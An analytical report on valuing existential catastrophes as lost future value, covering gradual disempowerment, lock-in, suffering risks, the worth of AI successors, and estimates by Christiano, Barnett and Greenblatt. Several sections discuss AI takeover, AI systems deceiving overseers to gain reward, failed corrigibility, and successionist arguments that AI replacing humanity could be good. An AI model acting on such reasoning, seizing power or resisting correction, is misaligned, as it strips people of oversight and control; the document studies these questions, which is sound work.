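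On these numbers, a 1 per cent chance of the takeover is as bad as a 4 per cent chance that a pandemic kills everyone. If a forecaster puts the pandemic at 8 per cent and the takeover at 3 per cent, the takeover is the bigger concern, with an expected loss of 3 percentage points of future value against 2 for the pandemic. If nobody would replace us, both outcomes would lose all future value, and the pandemic would be the bigger concern because it is more likely.

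The illustration also separates two AI catastrophes that kill everyone. An AI system that destroyed humanity and then broke down would leave room for others, while one that went on to settle space would not. The LessWrong post argues that the first case is a real possibility, because destroying humanity takes less capability than destroying it and surviving the result. The difference between the two cases makes it worth trying to lower the chance that a misaligned AI ever leaves Earth, even if we have already failed to stop it taking over. That work is pointless if the region would otherwise stay empty and the AI is worth nothing.

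Putting the loss from extinction at 25 per cent will seem grotesque to anyone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because eight billion people would die. The figure is a share of the value of the whole long-run future, and those deaths make almost no difference to that total.

### Comfortable humans without control

Humans could lose control without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, and so does the need for human work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

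If AI does work better and more cheaply than people, firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't. Workers no longer receive most of the income, so firms have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and companies can use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. Each step makes the next one harder to resist, and none requires an AI system to betray anyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

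AI systems might outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to meet basic needs, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction. The process could also leave people rich, living well on capital income or government payments while almost all economic activity served AI operations that had nothing to do with them. Kulveit and colleagues call this second outcome an "enormous loss of human potential" even if nobody lives worse than people do now. Yet they describe the cultural equivalent, in which human art flourishes at the margins of a culture made mostly by AI, as "not obviously bad in and of itself".

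Both reactions are reasonable, and how much value comfortable disempowerment retains depends on which is right. The case for a near-total loss rests on the size of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing some 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If value is proportional to the resources put to good use, as it roughly is on the total view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. People living splendidly around a single star would achieve about one part in 10<sup>22</sup>. Almost all the possible value would be lost unless the AI systems did something worthwhile with the remaining resources.

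People left with one star system after disempowerment would have lost almost all of the expected future value, even if humans would probably never have settled space. If there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans would have done so, and they would have stopped at the Milky Way, the expected future without disempowerment is still worth about 500 million star systems, based on the figure above of about 500 billion stars in an average galaxy. Keeping one star system therefore preserves about one 500-millionth of that value.

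Human disempowerment might not be a near-total loss, because there may be a limit to how good things can get, and a good human society could come fairly close to it. On such a view, common-sense utopia has an illustrative score of 0.8, so disempowered humans who lived as people do there would keep most of the value of the best feasible future. However, they would not have the final say over their own society. This might greatly lower the score for someone who cares about self-government, but not for someone who thinks that only pleasant experience matters. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the more extreme version to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

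Even with a limit on value, what the AI systems do elsewhere could matter a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a view that caps the total good and the total bad separately, at matching limits, and then adds them. If the human star system scores 0.8 and the AI systems run one other star system that is as bad as ours is good, the future as a whole scores zero. That other system would use only one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of a universe-wide civilisation's resources.

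Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a comfortable, powerless humanity, yet one could put the loss at 20 per cent and the other at nearly 100. The person with the higher estimate might also have to accept that, on the assumptions in the table, a valueless AI civilisation that looked after every human for ever while keeping everyone else out of space would be far worse than an AI system that killed us all and then collapsed. Some will take this as a reason to reject the assumptions.

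### Lock-in and how long it lasts

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run. A feature of the future is locked in at a particular time if its outcome was very uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. Ord had defined lock-in by what is almost impossible to change, which leaves open who must be unable to change it. Under the newer definition, a ruler who could give up his ideology tomorrow, but almost certainly never will, has locked it in.

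Extinction and good outcomes both count as lock-in on this definition, so lock-in as such has no fixed place on the scale. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 points or 20, its expected value is 60. Locking in the better future raises that value by two-thirds, and locking in the worse one lowers it by as much.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make very long lock-ins feasible. An institution could store its values in AI minds, keep copies in many places, and correct any errors digitally. If nobody was sure what the founders would have wanted, the institution could start up an unaltered copy and ask it. Such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it had most of the world's economic and military power behind it.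 They think aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt it.

People who call a regime permanent usually mean that it is very unlikely to end, and how unlikely makes a huge difference. Suppose civilisation has T years ahead of it, all equally valuable if people are free, and a regime takes power that has the same small chance h of ending in each year. The expected share of the future spent under the regime is

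(1 − e<sup>−hT</sup>) / hT

The expected loss is this share times the value lost in each year under the regime, plus the remaining share times the value lost in each year afterwards. The next table gives the result for a future of a million years.

| Yearly chance that the regime ends | Its years are worthless, then full recovery | Its years keep 40% of their value, then full recovery | Its years are worthless, then later years are half as good |
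|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 50.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 38% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.5% | 60% | 99.8% |

A regime with a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending lasts for about a century on average. That would be horrific for several generations, but the loss is almost nothing on this scale. The loss also depends on how long the future would be. If civilisation had a billion years ahead of it instead of a million, the regime with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending would lose us 0.1 per cent of future value, not 63 per cent. Greaves mentions a case in which a nuclear war or pandemic leaves the survivors at subsistence and advanced civilisation never returns. By the same arithmetic, nearly all of the loss in that case comes from the collapse being permanent.

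The last column is different because even a short regime, such as a dictatorship that fell after a century, could do permanent damage by deciding who owns the galaxies. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer, in which case whoever claims them first could hold them indefinitely.

Assuming a constant yearly chance of losing power is also probably too optimistic. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, and uses those to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. With a constant 10 per cent chance per period, it would be certain to fall eventually. Somebody judging such a government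 in its first decade, when it might well be gone in ten years, could easily put the expected loss far too low.

The value of each year under the regime may be even harder to judge than how long the regime would last. MacAskill thinks that after AGI, the subjects would more likely endorse the regime than secretly hate it, because it would have designed them to support it. It would not need surveillance or secret police. Those years could keep most of their value or almost none, depending on how much contentment is worth when somebody else has engineered it.

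### Outcomes worse than extinction

A future of vast and lasting suffering could have negative value, in which case the loss would exceed 100 per cent. MacAskill worries about global dictators in particular, because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for entertainment.

How far below zero such futures fall depends heavily on how we weigh suffering. On the scale where extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1, *No Easy Eutopia* gives the worst feasible future an illustrative score of −1 if it is as bad as the best is good, which is a loss of 200 per cent. On the view that there is a limit to how good things can get but not to how bad, the paper's illustrative score for the worst future is −10,000, a loss of 1,000,100 per cent.

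Suppose a forecaster expects the best feasible future unless something goes wrong, and puts the chance of extinction with no successor at 10 per cent and the chance of the worst feasible future at 0.1 per cent. Extinction adds 10 percentage points to the expected loss. If the worst future scores −1, it adds 0.2 points, and leaving it out would barely change the total. If it scores −10,000, it adds about 1,000 points and makes up 99 per cent of the total. Even a one in 100,000 chance of that future would add as much as the 10 per cent chance of extinction. Nobody can estimate a chance that small with any confidence, so the total would depend largely on a guess about one outcome.

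MacAskill's own weighting is much less extreme. He estimates that bad things such as suffering should count for around four to ten times as much as comparable good things. If the worst feasible future held as much suffering as the best one held happiness, it would score between −4 and −10. A chance of about 0.9 to 2 per cent of that future would then matter as much as the 10 per cent chance of extinction.

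How much worse than extinction the worst futures appear also depends on the benchmark. Measured against the best feasible future, extinction is a loss of 100 per cent and a worst future at −1 is a loss of 200 per cent. Suppose the benchmark is instead the future without a catastrophe, and that this future is worth only a tenth of the best feasible one, as MacAskill roughly expects. Extinction is still a loss of 100 per cent, but the worst future is now a loss of 1,100 per cent. A pessimist about ordinary futures who switches to this benchmark will therefore report that the worst outcomes are eleven times as bad as extinction instead of twice as bad, even though her view of both outcomes is unchanged.

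Percentage losses make no sense if the expected future has negative value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a civilisation like ours spreading through space, taking farmed and wild animals with it. When they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, the result was positive, because happy humans and their descendants dominated. When they used the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight, suffering wild animals dominated and the result was negative. Suppose the expected future is worth −5 points. Extinction would be an improvement, raising the value to zero, but dividing the change by the starting value in the usual way still gives a loss of 100 per cent.

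Brauner and Grosse-Holz have low confidence in the model's inputs, and think the expected future is positive on many moral views. Future people and their descendants will probably care about some of the things we care about, or about things we are indifferent to, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we think is bad. This is a decent argument for using the scale at all, though it will not persuade people who give preventing suffering far more weight than creating happiness.

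## How much is a world run by AI successors worth?

The AI civilisation that kept aliens out of our part of space scored zero because the example assumed that it would create nothing of value. This assumption matters most for someone whose main worry is AI takeover. If she puts the chance of takeover at 20 per cent and thinks the successors would keep none of the value of a human future, her expected loss is 20 per cent. If she thinks they would keep 90 per cent of it, the loss is 2 per cent.

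Some definitions of existential catastrophe already assume an answer to this question. Greaves argues that human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of another species because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to build large, prosperous societies. If AI systems had both, she thinks, replacing us need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. The successors might not even have to be sentient, because they could still fill the future with other beings who live very well.

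Ord, by contrast, counts any new moral agents we create as part of humanity. He singles out humans because we are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If nobody were left on Earth except a civilisation of AI systems that reason carefully about right and wrong but have no experiences, humanity would arguably have survived in Ord's sense and gone extinct in Greaves's. Neither definition settles how much of the future's value this civilisation would keep.

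### Two sets of numbers

Matthew Barnett's *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best case that AI could cause a catastrophe this century. In the comments that December, Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt argued about how bad it would be for humans to lose power, and both tried to estimate the value of a world run by AI successors in numbers.

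On 23 December Greenblatt wrote that AI systems that had taken over would probably achieve something like 10 to 30 per cent of the value of a future under human control. He would be much happier to turn the universe over to aliens, who he thought might achieve 50 to 90 per cent. Barnett called this a "pretty bizarre" view, since AI systems learn from human data and aliens don't. The next day, after Greenblatt asked him exactly how much value he thought would survive, Barnett gave his own ranking:

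| Future | Value to Barnett |
|---|---|
| Aligned AI built tomorrow | 100% |
| Aligned AI built in 100 years | 50% |
| Unaligned AI built in 100 years | 25% |
| Unaligned AI built tomorrow | 15% |

After a long argument about whether humans deserve a special place in the calculation, Barnett's figure for unaligned AI, 15 per cent, fell inside Greenblatt's range. Greenblatt had already begun to suspect that they had only minor quantitative disagreements. But his range applies only to AI systems that have seized power, while Barnett's figure covers unaligned AI in general, which Barnett mostly doesn't expect to stage a coup.

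Greenblatt also pointed Barnett to Paul Christiano's essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018). Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about 25 per cent of the value we lose by building it. He added that with more thought, his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90 per cent.

The three guesses all fall between 10 and 30 per cent, but they are weak evidence. Greenblatt said he almost entirely agreed with Christiano's essay, and Barnett had just reread it, so the guesses are not independent. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about his exact numbers. Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question, and he doubted that the people he would defer to had spent a combined three years on it.

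Barnett's most unusual number is the 50 per cent for aligned AI in a century. Another commenter asked why the drop was so large, since a simple sum of welfare over the long future would hardly change. Barnett replied that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people alive now, their communities and relationships, our present values, and the existence of sentient beings with good experiences. Much of that will be gone in 100 years. This may also be why he rates unaligned AI tomorrow below unaligned AI in a century, when it could not harm anyone he knows.

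These preferences make a large difference to whether we should delay AI. Suppose we could guarantee aligned AI by waiting a century. Barnett would value waiting at 50 points, so he would prefer to build AI tomorrow if the chance of alignment was above about 41 per cent (0.41 × 100 + 0.59 × 15 is about 50). Someone who cared only about the long run could agree with him that unaligned AI is worth 15 per cent as much as aligned AI and still want to wait unless alignment was almost certain, because she thinks the delay would barely reduce the value of the future.

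### Where would a successor's values come from?

Greenblatt's low figure depends on the AI systems having taken over. He used "takeover" to mean an AI coup or revolution, and put the chance of one at perhaps 25 per cent. He thought a takeover would be strong evidence that people had failed to build the AI they wanted. He expected to feel better about capable AI systems that could not take over, or chose not to.

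An invented example shows how much learning that an AI system has seized power can change the estimate. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the system has good values. If it ran the world, it would keep 80 per cent of the future's value if its values were good and nothing if they were bad, so the expected retained value is 56 per cent. Now suppose that a system with good values would seize power in 10 per cent of cases and one with bad values in 40 per cent. Once we learn that a system has seized power, the chance that its values are good falls from 70 per cent to 37, and the expected retained value falls from 56 per cent to 29.

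Barnett did not think a takeover would be strong evidence of bad values. He also found "takeover" hard to define, asking whether Europe took over the world in the age of imperialism and whether smart people control it now. He thought AI takeover was close to inevitable and not bad in itself on some definitions, and bad but unlikely on others.

Tom Davidson gives a better reason to doubt the inference in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). A system with excellent long-term goals could also have reason to take over, since power would help it achieve them. The main things holding it back would be corrigibility (its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and respect for laws and other people's property. A takeover therefore shows mainly that training failed to instil these traits. In the example, if systems with good and bad values were equally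 likely to seize power, the retained value would stay at 56 per cent.

Davidson does not go that far. If training for corrigibility failed, training for good values probably went worse too. We also know less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so the worst AI values could be very far from the average. Even if AI systems have better values than people on average, the ones that seize power might not.

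Barnett argues for a higher value partly because AI systems learn from our data and their developers will try hard, at least at first, to make them share our aims. He thinks preferring aliens to AI is a bit like preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants. Greenblatt asked him to imagine a system that had spent the equivalent of 100 million years predicting the next word of low-quality web text and generated data. Developers would then have selected aggressively for getting results, which would favour systems that tricked their overseers and ruthlessly pursued reward. Greenblatt admitted that this was somewhat worse than he expected in a typical future. Barnett replied that evolution and culture also reward deception, and that what people say they would do as dictator of the world often differs from what they would really do.

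Both describe real pressures, and the value of a successor depends on which of them shapes its goals more. Reading everything humans have written helps a system understand human values well, but it could understand them without sharing them, as a fraudster understands his victims' values. Greenblatt's example shows how a system might learn to deceive the people who score it, but is weaker evidence of what the system would do with a galaxy once there was nobody left to deceive.

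The value placed on aliens is harder to explain. Barnett suspected a bias towards beings that evolved. Greenblatt argued that aliens are in roughly our position, so we should be willing to swap places with them. He also puts less weight on the parts of his values that look like accidents of human evolution. He would feel much the same about dogs that somebody had carefully made as intelligent as people. Christiano also finds the golden rule compelling for aliens. He describes a deliberately outlandish plan in which we would evolve a civilisation in a simulation, then give it control of our world if tests showed it was kind enough to make the same offer to others.

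The willingness to swap is an appealing idea about fairness, but we can't infer from it what the aliens would do with the stars. If Greenblatt's 50 to 90 per cent partly reflects fairness towards them, it doesn't measure quite the same thing as his 10 to 30 per cent for AI, which is a forecast of what AI systems would do. Barnett also makes the fair point that aliens capable of reaching us might have redesigned themselves or built AI systems of their own.

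### Conscious successors and dull ones

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (Barnett, 2024) argues that low estimates often come from a stereotype, the "paperclip maximiser" that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People who picture this naturally expect a future under unaligned AI to have almost no value. Barnett thinks unaligned systems will probably be conscious, and will share many of our social and moral concepts. *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (April 2024) summarises his disagreements with other people who worry about AI, including his view that satisfying an AI system's preferences is good for its own sake, even if we dislike its values.

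This last view could greatly raise the value of succession. If satisfied preferences are what matters, a civilisation of AI systems that get what they want is doing well, even if their wants may seem boring to us. If good experiences matter instead, we need to know whether the systems have experiences and what they are like. If value also requires things like love, knowledge and beauty, we need to know whether the successors care about those. People who hold these different views could therefore value the same AI civilisation very differently.

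Christiano distinguishes an AI that *is* good, meaning that its own welfare matters, from an AI that *wants* good things. Compassion makes the two easy to confuse. We should not mistreat a conscious AI, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it decides to do with the universe. He thinks the long-run future depends mostly on what AI systems want. People who are relaxed about succession tend to compare AI to our children. Christiano finds it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and doing some strange equivalent of maximising profit, though he doesn't think either comparison is accurate.

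Even a very dull AI civilisation might contain a lot of welfare by accident, because the minds that run its factories and plan its expansion might be conscious and content. A critic in the comments under Barnett's essay replied that economic production would probably not account for most of the beings in the future. This seems right if anyone in that future sets out to create happy minds for their own sake, because they could produce far more welfare from the same resources. But the critic also conceded that no single consideration made a clear and strong case that unaligned AI would be less valuable.

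The accidental minds might also be miserable. Pain is an effective way to control behaviour, which is presumably why it evolved, and an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to avoid using pain where it was useful. Learning that successors are conscious is therefore good news only if we also expect their lives to be good.

The argument for a value near zero is more general and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He holds that human value is fragile, so a future lacking even one important part of it could be worth almost nothing. A civilisation with no dislike of boredom, for example, might replay a single perfect experience for ever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the reasoning in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Two goals can agree across all the ordinary options and still lead to completely different choices when a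 powerful optimiser searches a vast space for the most extreme option. An AI whose goals were nearly right would then produce a future that was, by our standards, no better than a random one.

Carlsmith's *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024) raises several doubts about this argument. Paperclips are very far from human values, so we can learn little from them about what follows from a small mistake. If an AI instead tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of what those words mean, it is much less clear that disaster follows. The AI might not optimise so hard, and it might reach a point where it wants no more resources. It might also care at least somewhat about how things go by our standards, and Carlsmith thinks even a modest amount of such "niceness" could fairly easily prevent the problem.

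How much it would help for AI successors to be nice to humans again depends on whether value has a limit. Suppose an AI civilisation spends 1 per cent of its resources on what humans would have wanted and wastes the rest. If value is proportional to resources, the future keeps about 1 per cent of its value. If value has a limit, it perhaps keeps most of it. Carlsmith points out that someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering is comparatively fine with a universe of staples or rocks, because staples and rocks don't suffer. Such a person might not mind paperclips either.

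At the opposite extreme, some people think AI successors could be worth more than we are. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls them "AI successionists". One of them, Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that happens to carry it, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a newsletter version of the Vox story. If AI could carry the flame much further and create forms of bliss and moral value we could never dream of, he asks, shouldn't we let it?

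On this view succession might keep 200 per cent of the value of a human future, or a million per cent, and preventing it would be the catastrophe. This follows if we accept the total view and also assume that the AI systems are conscious or will create beings who are, that they will use the galaxies to produce bliss, and that humans could not do the same. But those assumptions cover nearly everything in dispute. In Greenblatt's ideal future, almost all of the resources would go not to literal humans but to beings that have much better experiences than ours or need far fewer resources to run. Christiano likewise says that both sides can want the universe to be full of morally valuable AI in the end. They disagree about whether we should hand over to whatever AI we can build today or keep the option of thinking about it first.

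The option to hand over later can be worth a lot. Suppose a future run by humans would be worth 60 points, and one run by AI successors is equally likely to be worth 90 or 10. Handing over now is worth 50 points on average. If humans keep control, find out which kind of successor they would get, and hand over only to the good kind, the average is 75. This is why Christiano would prefer aligned AI even to an unaligned system that was probably good. He treats good unaligned successors as a plan B in case alignment proves too hard.

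He also sets a high standard for plan B. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing and aligned AI is worth 100 points, a good successor must keep at least 90 per cent of the value. Greenblatt's estimate for AI systems that seize power falls far short of that, and even the top of his range for aliens only just reaches it.

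### Seizure and consent

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended succession in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He thinks it is inevitable that AI systems or augmented humans will succeed us. He argues that nobody runs the world or can impose a single plan on it, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

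Even if all of this is correct, it shows only that succession will happen, and Sutton agrees that it could go well or badly. He has separate reasons for optimism. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building one would be a great success. He also sees succession as one of the great stages of the universe, after stars, planets and life, because minds would design and understand intelligence, which living things have only copied until now. In his view, we can choose to see AI systems as our offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough that we should be open to change.

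Patel objected that kinship is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would still worry about handing power to a generation that was going to turn into Nazis. Similarly, he said, someone unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. By the end, the two men's views were fairly close. Patel wanted to give AI systems something like the honesty and integrity that parents try to teach children, without deciding what the children should do with their lives. Sutton liked this and added that any change should be voluntary.

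Consent matters partly because it is evidence about the successors' values. If AI systems seize power, some of their training went wrong, but if well-informed people chose their successors carefully over a long time, those successors probably have values that people can respect. Greenblatt would be happy with such a handover. He imagines existing humans thinking about whom to trust for as long as that was useful, then deferring to slightly smarter beings, who would think for a long time and defer to others in turn. An AI civilisation that came to power this way could be worth nearly as much as a human future, or more, even if one that seized power was worth 10 per cent as much.

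But people could also consent for bad reasons. Christiano worries that developers will soon be able to make AI systems so good at attracting sympathy that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises the possibility that an ideology could persuade humanity to give up setting its own goals. It mentions Way of the Future, a religion founded in 2015 that promoted the worship of a godhead based on AI. A handover after such a campaign would be peaceful, but it would be poor evidence that the successors deserved it. It also matters whose consent counts, because, as Sutton himself observes, most people now have little influence on who controls states or nuclear weapons.

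Some people will think a coup is wrong even if the new rulers do wonderful things, and this judgment does not fit easily on a scale of future value. On the total view, harm to people alive now counts for very little, so a coup and a voluntary handover would get almost the same score if they produced the same civilisation. Anyone who thinks the two are very different must either give legitimate rule a large value of its own or treat the wrongness of the coup as a separate objection that the percentage leaves out.

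The value of a world run by AI successors also depends on how much human continuity matters. Greenblatt thinks we should let all humans live for as long as they want, but calculates that a trillionth of future resources would easily be enough, although he is sympathetic to setting aside a millionth or even a thousandth. By his accounting, a takeover that spares everyone is only slightly better than one that kills everyone. Barnett doesn't identify much with the species either, and says he might feel closer to an AI trained to imitate him than to humanity in general. But someone might believe that half of the future's value depends on people like us still being here and running their own affairs. She can't value a world of AI successors at more than 50 per cent of a human future unless she thinks they would be better than us in every other way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, professes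 a similar preference for human continuity. According to Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in May 2026 that the company wanted to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

### Compared with which humans?

So far this report has counted a human future as 100 per cent without saying what it would contain. MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that this matters because an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Believing that a civilisation is better than an empty universe is therefore not enough reason to think a takeover would be bad in the long run. One must also believe that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one.

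MacAskill suspects that most readers do judge whether an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, but he doesn't see why they should be willing to make that comparison and not others. If we can make it, we can presumably also ask whether the future would be better if the United States dominated the world than if China did. MacAskill thinks human futures probably vary dramatically in value, even if they are all far more like one another than like anything AI would build.

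The human future might be a dictatorship. Davidson compares an AI takeover with a takeover by a person or small group using AI, and leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and so does ordinary life, whereas developers reward AI systems for being kind and can monitor them far more closely. The AI models he knew in January 2025 struck him as nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. Like MacAskill, he expects people who seize the world to be crueller than average, and he thinks AI systems are less prone to sadism and revenge. An AI clever enough to take over would probably avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human might make, though a human who took AI advice could avoid them too.

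He raises serious counterarguments himself. Dictators often behave badly to keep power, and one with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less need to. More importantly, much of the training of future AI systems may consist of completing tasks in automated environments, which rewards efficiency and getting the job done, not kindness. Systems with such drives might waste much of the future on things of no value to anyone, though he still expects them to create a lot that humans would value. In a reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

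Davidson's comparison matters to the measure even for someone who thinks he is wrong. Suppose that a future in which humans share power is worth 100 points, while a human dictatorship and an AI takeover are worth 20 each. If a future without an AI takeover has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a human dictatorship, it is worth 76 points on average. An AI takeover then preserves 26 per cent of the value of human control, compared with 20 per cent if humans were certain to share power and 100 per cent if a dictatorship were certain.

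Carlsmith takes this line of thought further in *An even deeper atheism*. If small differences in values lead to worthless futures, other people are dangerous too. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of blissful experiences inside machines, which Yudkowsky regards as a disaster. Two utilitarians who disagreed slightly about the best kind of pleasure would each regard the other's ideal universe as no better than one full of paperclips. At its limit, the argument implies that the future has value only if I become its dictator, and perhaps only if I do so before I read another book and change my mind. Carlsmith doesn't accept this, and thinks a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, the general argument from fragility is too strong, and anyone who gives AI successors a value near zero needs a more specific reason to think AI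 systems differ from us in the ways that matter.

Humans might also treat AI badly. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening us without mistreating them. So if AI systems turn out to be conscious, a world they run could be worth more, and a world where humans control them could be worth less. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI, and point out that some humans are sadists and sociopaths.

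People could also change how much AI succession is worth. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill suggests trying to ensure that, if superintelligent AI does take over, it treats humans well and builds a more flourishing civilisation than it otherwise would have. Raising the share of value retained after a takeover from 10 to 20 per cent would do as much good, on this scale, as cutting the probability of takeover by a ninth. A forecaster who assigned zero value to every takeover could miss this benefit.

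### A small decision tree

We can put the main judgments together in a short calculation. The successors are either conscious or not. If they are, we add the value of their own lives to the value of their projects, meaning everything else they do with the future's resources, including any other beings they create. If they aren't, their own lives are worth nothing, but their projects may still be worth something, as in Greaves's example of unfeeling AI systems that create happy beings. With a future under human control as 100 per cent,

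retained value = (chance they are conscious × value of their lives and projects) + (chance they are not × value of their projects)

The inputs below are invented. The pessimist expects a takeover by something like the automated PepsiCo, and the optimist expects successors who learned most of their values from us.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the successors are conscious | 50% | 90% |
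| Value of their lives, if conscious | 8% | 45% |
| Value of their projects, if conscious | 12% | 35% |
| Value of their projects, if not conscious | 2% | 10% |
| Retained value | 11% | 73% |

If both put the chance of takeover at 20 per cent, the pessimist's expected loss is about 18 per cent of future value and the optimist's is about 5 per cent. That difference is enough to change how each would rank takeover against other dangers.

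The disagreement between the optimist and the pessimist depends more on what conscious successors' lives and projects would be worth than on whether the successors would be conscious, although consciousness gets most of the attention in discussions of AI welfare. If the pessimist became 90 per cent sure that the successors would be conscious and changed nothing else, her figure would rise only from 11 per cent to 18 per cent. If she stayed at 50 per cent but accepted the optimist's view of what conscious successors' lives and projects would be worth, it would rise to 41 per cent. Greater confidence in consciousness could even lower her figure. If she thought that conscious successors would lead miserable lives, worth −30 per cent, her figure would be −8 per cent at 50 per cent confidence in consciousness and −16 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. The loss from a takeover would then exceed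 the whole value of the human future.

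## Who has estimated AI risk in this unit, and what did they find?

The pessimist's 18 per cent and the optimist's 5 per cent are invented, and real estimates of this kind are rare. The clearest come from Christiano, who gave one in 2019 and another in 2021. Also in 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed researchers about large losses of future value. All of this came before ChatGPT, and the few specialists involved may think differently now.

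### Christiano's 10 per cent

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (August 2019), Christiano put the "doominess" of AI alignment at 10 per cent, meaning that our failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by 10 per cent. He said he had made the number up, and he thought the true figure was below 50 per cent, and above 10 per cent if AI came soon. He warned that he would give different numbers if asked again, except that he sometimes anchored on his earlier answers.

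Even a made-up number helped him decide whether working on alignment was worthwhile. He thought that a really good understanding of the problem might cut the loss from 10 per cent to 5. If one more researcher could achieve a thousandth of that improvement, she would save one part in 20,000 of the future's expected value, which he considered worthwhile. If the loss were really 3 per cent and half of it were preventable, she would save about one part in 67,000. That would still be a lot if the future is as large as longtermists (people who give priority to the long-run future) believe.

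Christiano also had a general reason to expect a low figure. He argued that few things can each destroy 10 per cent of the future's expected value, because otherwise there would be nothing left. He guessed that a hundred such things would leave about a thousandth of the value, but doubted his arithmetic. The correct figure is about one part in 38,000.

Readers of the Alignment Newsletter, where Rohin Shah summarised the interview some months later, found this argument odd. One imagined several Death Stars waiting to attack the Earth, each of which would destroy 90 per cent of whatever value remained. Expected value would fall from 100 to 10, then to 1, then to 0.1, but never reach zero. We can't infer that a danger is small because it would be depressing if there were many like it.

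A version of the argument works for the fraction of expected value lost. Suppose half of all possible worlds contain a hundred dangers that each remove 10 per cent of the remaining value, and the other half contain none. Nearly all the expected value is in the safe worlds, so any one danger destroys only about 0.0003 per cent of the total. But people who might be living in a dangerous world can take little reassurance from this, because each danger there still removes 10 per cent of the remaining value.

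Shah wrote that Christiano thought "AI risk" reduced the future's expected value by roughly 10 per cent, but Christiano's estimate was narrower than that. It covered only cases where people tried to build an AI that would do what they wanted and got one that wasn't even trying to. He said that it left out most of what people normally worry about. It would not include, for example, a dictator with obedient AI systems.

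According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, also from August 2019, Shah guessed there was a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against us, even without extra effort from longtermists. In the newsletter he described this as a 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than extinction. His estimate implies a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, so a list of forecasts could record both him and Christiano as "10 per cent", even though Christiano meant a share of value rather than the probability of an event.

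Christiano gave his second estimate in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Filan offered the usual definition of existential risk, a drop in humanity's prospects about as drastic as extinction. Christiano replied that he had no clear line between drastic drops and moderate ones, and often thought in terms of the "expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost". He guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10 or 20 per cent worse.

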